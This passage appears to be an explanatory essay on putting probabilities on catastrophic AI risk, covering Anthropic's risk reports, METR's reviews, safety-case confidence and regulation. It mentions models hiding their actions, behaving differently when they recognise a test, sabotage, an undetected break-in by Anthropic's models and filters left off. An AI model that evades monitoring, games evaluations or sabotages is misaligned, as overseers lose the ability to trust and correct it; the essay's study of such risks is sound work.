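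The August report has more structure. The blogger thezvi (2026) goes through its argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic splits the risk into types of misalignment and treats each as the product of the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. It fills in this formula with verbal claims. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations, and "somewhat likely" that people would prevent the resulting harm. If those phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance of unprevented harm is 2%. If "very unlikely" instead means one in 10,000, the chance is 0.004%, or 500 times lower.

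According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims supported calling the risk "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This change adjusts for the possibility that the argument is flawed, using words rather than numbers. Thezvi agrees with the change and doubts several of the claims. Anthropic concedes that many of the claims would fail together if its models turned out to be good at hiding what they do.

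The same report disclosed a different kind of flaw. In February Anthropic had listed filters that block dangerous requests among its protections against biological weapons, but exchanges with contractors went without them for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody has reported any harm from this, but a safety argument that depends on a filter is weaker if the filter is off for some users.

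### An outside reviewer agrees, with reservations

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the 2025 assessment with access to unredacted drafts and to Anthropic's staff. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the overall verdict but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three main claims behind it. METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how well monitoring would work and how unlikely the model was to misbehave. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had improved its argument in response to the review.

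METR describes the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body of its review. In 2025 nobody had reason to care about the difference, but ten months later Anthropic relied mainly on a change from "very low" to "low" to tell the public that the risk had risen.

METR also reviewed the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time the reviewers found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. They worried most that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. They also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more. They said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability.

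A few weeks without a catastrophe are almost no evidence of how often catastrophes happen. By the rule of three, six such weeks show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26 a year. METR more reasonably inferred that weeks of public use would probably expose a model that often misbehaves or is much more capable than its tests suggested. That inference doesn't cover a model that would misbehave only rarely, or only when the stakes were high.

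It also assumes that someone would notice an incident. The office of US Congressman Greg Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, its models' first break-in happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking through its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A reviewer in May or June could have cited a record of no incidents when one had already happened.

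The closest thing to an expert panel in these reports is a staff survey. Anthropic's rating for automated research depends on whether Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to answer this question, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The employees were well placed to judge, since the question concerns their own work and events will soon show whether they were right. However, they work for the company that wants to use the model, and their answers are estimates of what the model can do, not of how likely a catastrophe is.

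Judgement of this kind is becoming more important as models become too capable for existing tests to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, according to Axios, the company was less confident than before about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

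Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff draft the reports, and the chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. A company trust can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but cautions that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

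### Putting numbers on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident someone should be in such an argument. Their example argued that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the ability to help attackers. The argument rests on two claims, each supported by further claims and evidence: that the system would not make conventional attacks easier in any realistic setting, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

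The researchers separate the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. If a weather forecaster predicts sunshine, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, confidence in the forecast is 95%. A developer who claims a system is safe has no comparable record, so someone has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be correct.

Barrett and colleagues proposed getting these probabilities from a Delphi exercise in which language models play all the experts. They argue that human judgements are hard for outsiders to reproduce because such judgements are subjective and the reasoning behind them is often hidden. Anyone with the same models and instructions can run the exercise again, which would help an auditor who suspects that a developer has chosen convenient numbers. But repeating an estimate does not make it more accurate, and language models tend to make the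 same errors as one another.

They then combined the probabilities for a small fragment of the case, seven components that all have to hold. One method multiplies the probabilities, which assumes the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one, which gives the lowest possible confidence however the components are related. With 99.3% confidence in each component, the first method gives 0.993^7, or 95.2%, and the second gives 1 − 7 × 0.007, or 95.1%.

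| Confidence in each component | Seven components, product | Seven components, sum of doubts | Seventy components, product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 48% | 30% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 49% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 93% |

The researchers expected developers to find 99.3% very hard to justify, especially for claims about the future, and a complete case harder still. The last column shows a possible reason, although the number seventy is invented. The researchers left open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

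Even 95% confidence in the claim is far from enough to meet the one-in-a-million target. With a 5% chance that the claim is false, the target is met only if the yearly chance of catastrophe, should the claim be false, is below one in 50,000. A developer who can't show that would have to keep the claim's total chance of being false below one in a million, or about one in seven million for each of the seven components.

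Barrett and colleagues suggest two ways to make the task easier. A developer could support one claim with several different arguments, which Ord and colleagues also suggest as protection against a flawed argument. Or the developer could make a weaker claim, for example that the chance of harm causing more than a given number of deaths is at most a stated percentage. The developer can be more confident in such a claim, but someone then has to justify the percentage, which for catastrophic harms is the original problem.

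They still found the process useful, because putting a probability on each part of the argument helps a developer see which doubts matter most. They also recommend that outsiders look for flaws in the argument, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Both practices are useful even if nobody believes the final percentage.

### What the law asks for

Engineering standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much checking a given level of danger requires, so a manufacturer can support a claim about probability indirectly, by showing that it followed the standard. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard.

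Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models. They have to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these and that specialists don't agree on what they are. Developers can express their estimates as probability distributions or as verbal scores, so the code permits verbal ratings like Anthropic's. Developers also propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

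The definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, includes a severity threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For likelihood, the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but they can choose the method.

Neither the code nor the Californian law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or prescribes a way of questioning experts. The NRC's waste programme has had guidance on when and how to question experts since 1996, in NUREG-1563.

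### Limits, inputs or thresholds

Russell wants governments to set a numerical limit and developers to prove that they are below it. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing its own results. Anthropic's rating rose in August, but there was no rule for what should happen at "low", and Axios reports that the company did not slow development broadly. thezvi expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it.

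A legal limit would also address a problem Anthropic raises in its policy. The company used to promise to bring its own risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but it dropped this promise in 2026, arguing that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace. A limit that binds all developers removes that excuse, at least where one country can enforce it. The main danger is that companies would produce the required number whether or not they had evidence for it, as NASA's managers did.

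Nuclear regulators mostly treat elicited numbers as one input among several. When NRC staff used the pipe panel's estimates, they added a margin, and the commission still wanted more layers of protection. If an estimate turns out to be a hundred times too low, those layers still work. Touzet and colleagues favour a similar combination of probabilities and guarantees for AI. But outsiders may not be able to tell how much the estimate influenced the decision, and a developer could emphasise it only when it was favourable.

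Anthropic's policy uses thresholds without probabilities. A model crosses the research threshold, for example, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Claims that a model has or hasn't crossed such a threshold are about the present or near future, so people can test them and find them wrong, which is an advantage over a forecast of catastrophe.

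Even with thresholds, someone still has to judge probabilities. Once a model has enough access and ability to make sabotage plausible, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that the model won't carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds" of a global catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as strong or substantially higher, and it would prefer third parties to decide.

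A regulator can combine the three approaches. It could use a capability threshold to decide which developers must submit a safety case, and elicited probabilities to find the safety case's weak points. Whether it should also enforce a numerical limit depends on how strong elicited probabilities are as evidence.

### Three uses of an elicited number

Ranking risks requires less accuracy from expert judgement than its other uses do. If a panel underestimates every risk by a factor of a hundred, its ranking is still correct. The two American earthquake studies of the 1980s gave different hazard levels but ranked the reactor sites in much the same order. Anthropic's ratings are also most useful as a ranking, since they show which threats it considers worst and that one of them has grown. A ranking can be wrong when the errors differ between risks, for example because one danger is easier to imagine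 than another.

A regulator can also use elicitation to show that a developer misses a target. This takes better evidence than ranking does, but one well-supported route to disaster with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 is enough, and nobody has to estimate the others. Experts who overlook a route make the total too low, so correcting their mistake would not bring the developer within the target.

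Certifying that the developer meets the target requires an upper limit on the combined probability of all the routes, including the ones nobody has thought of. The uses also differ in how much error they can tolerate. Suppose a panel's estimates may be up to 1,000 times too high or too low, which is less than the error in the NASA managers' figure.

| Panel's estimate per year | Range for the true probability | Result against one in a million |
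| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-2 | 10^-5 to nearly 1 | Missed |
| 10^-4 | 10^-7 to 10^-1 | Undecided |
| 10^-6 | 10^-9 to 10^-3 | Undecided |
| 10^-9 | 10^-12 to 10^-6 | Met |

In the two middle rows, whether the developer may go ahead depends on who has the burden of proof. It may if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. An estimate exactly equal to the target does not help a developer that has to prove safety. In Lohn's terms, a belief in catastrophe above one in a million shows that the target is missed, while certification requires a plausibility of catastrophe below one in a million.

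The consequences of a mistake differ too. A wrong ranking may waste some money, and a wrong refusal delays a useful system, perhaps while a less careful competitor goes ahead. A wrong certificate could lead to people losing control of an AI system. To be sure of avoiding that with the panel in the table, a regulator would have to require an estimate of one in a billion, where experts have even less of a record than at one in a million.
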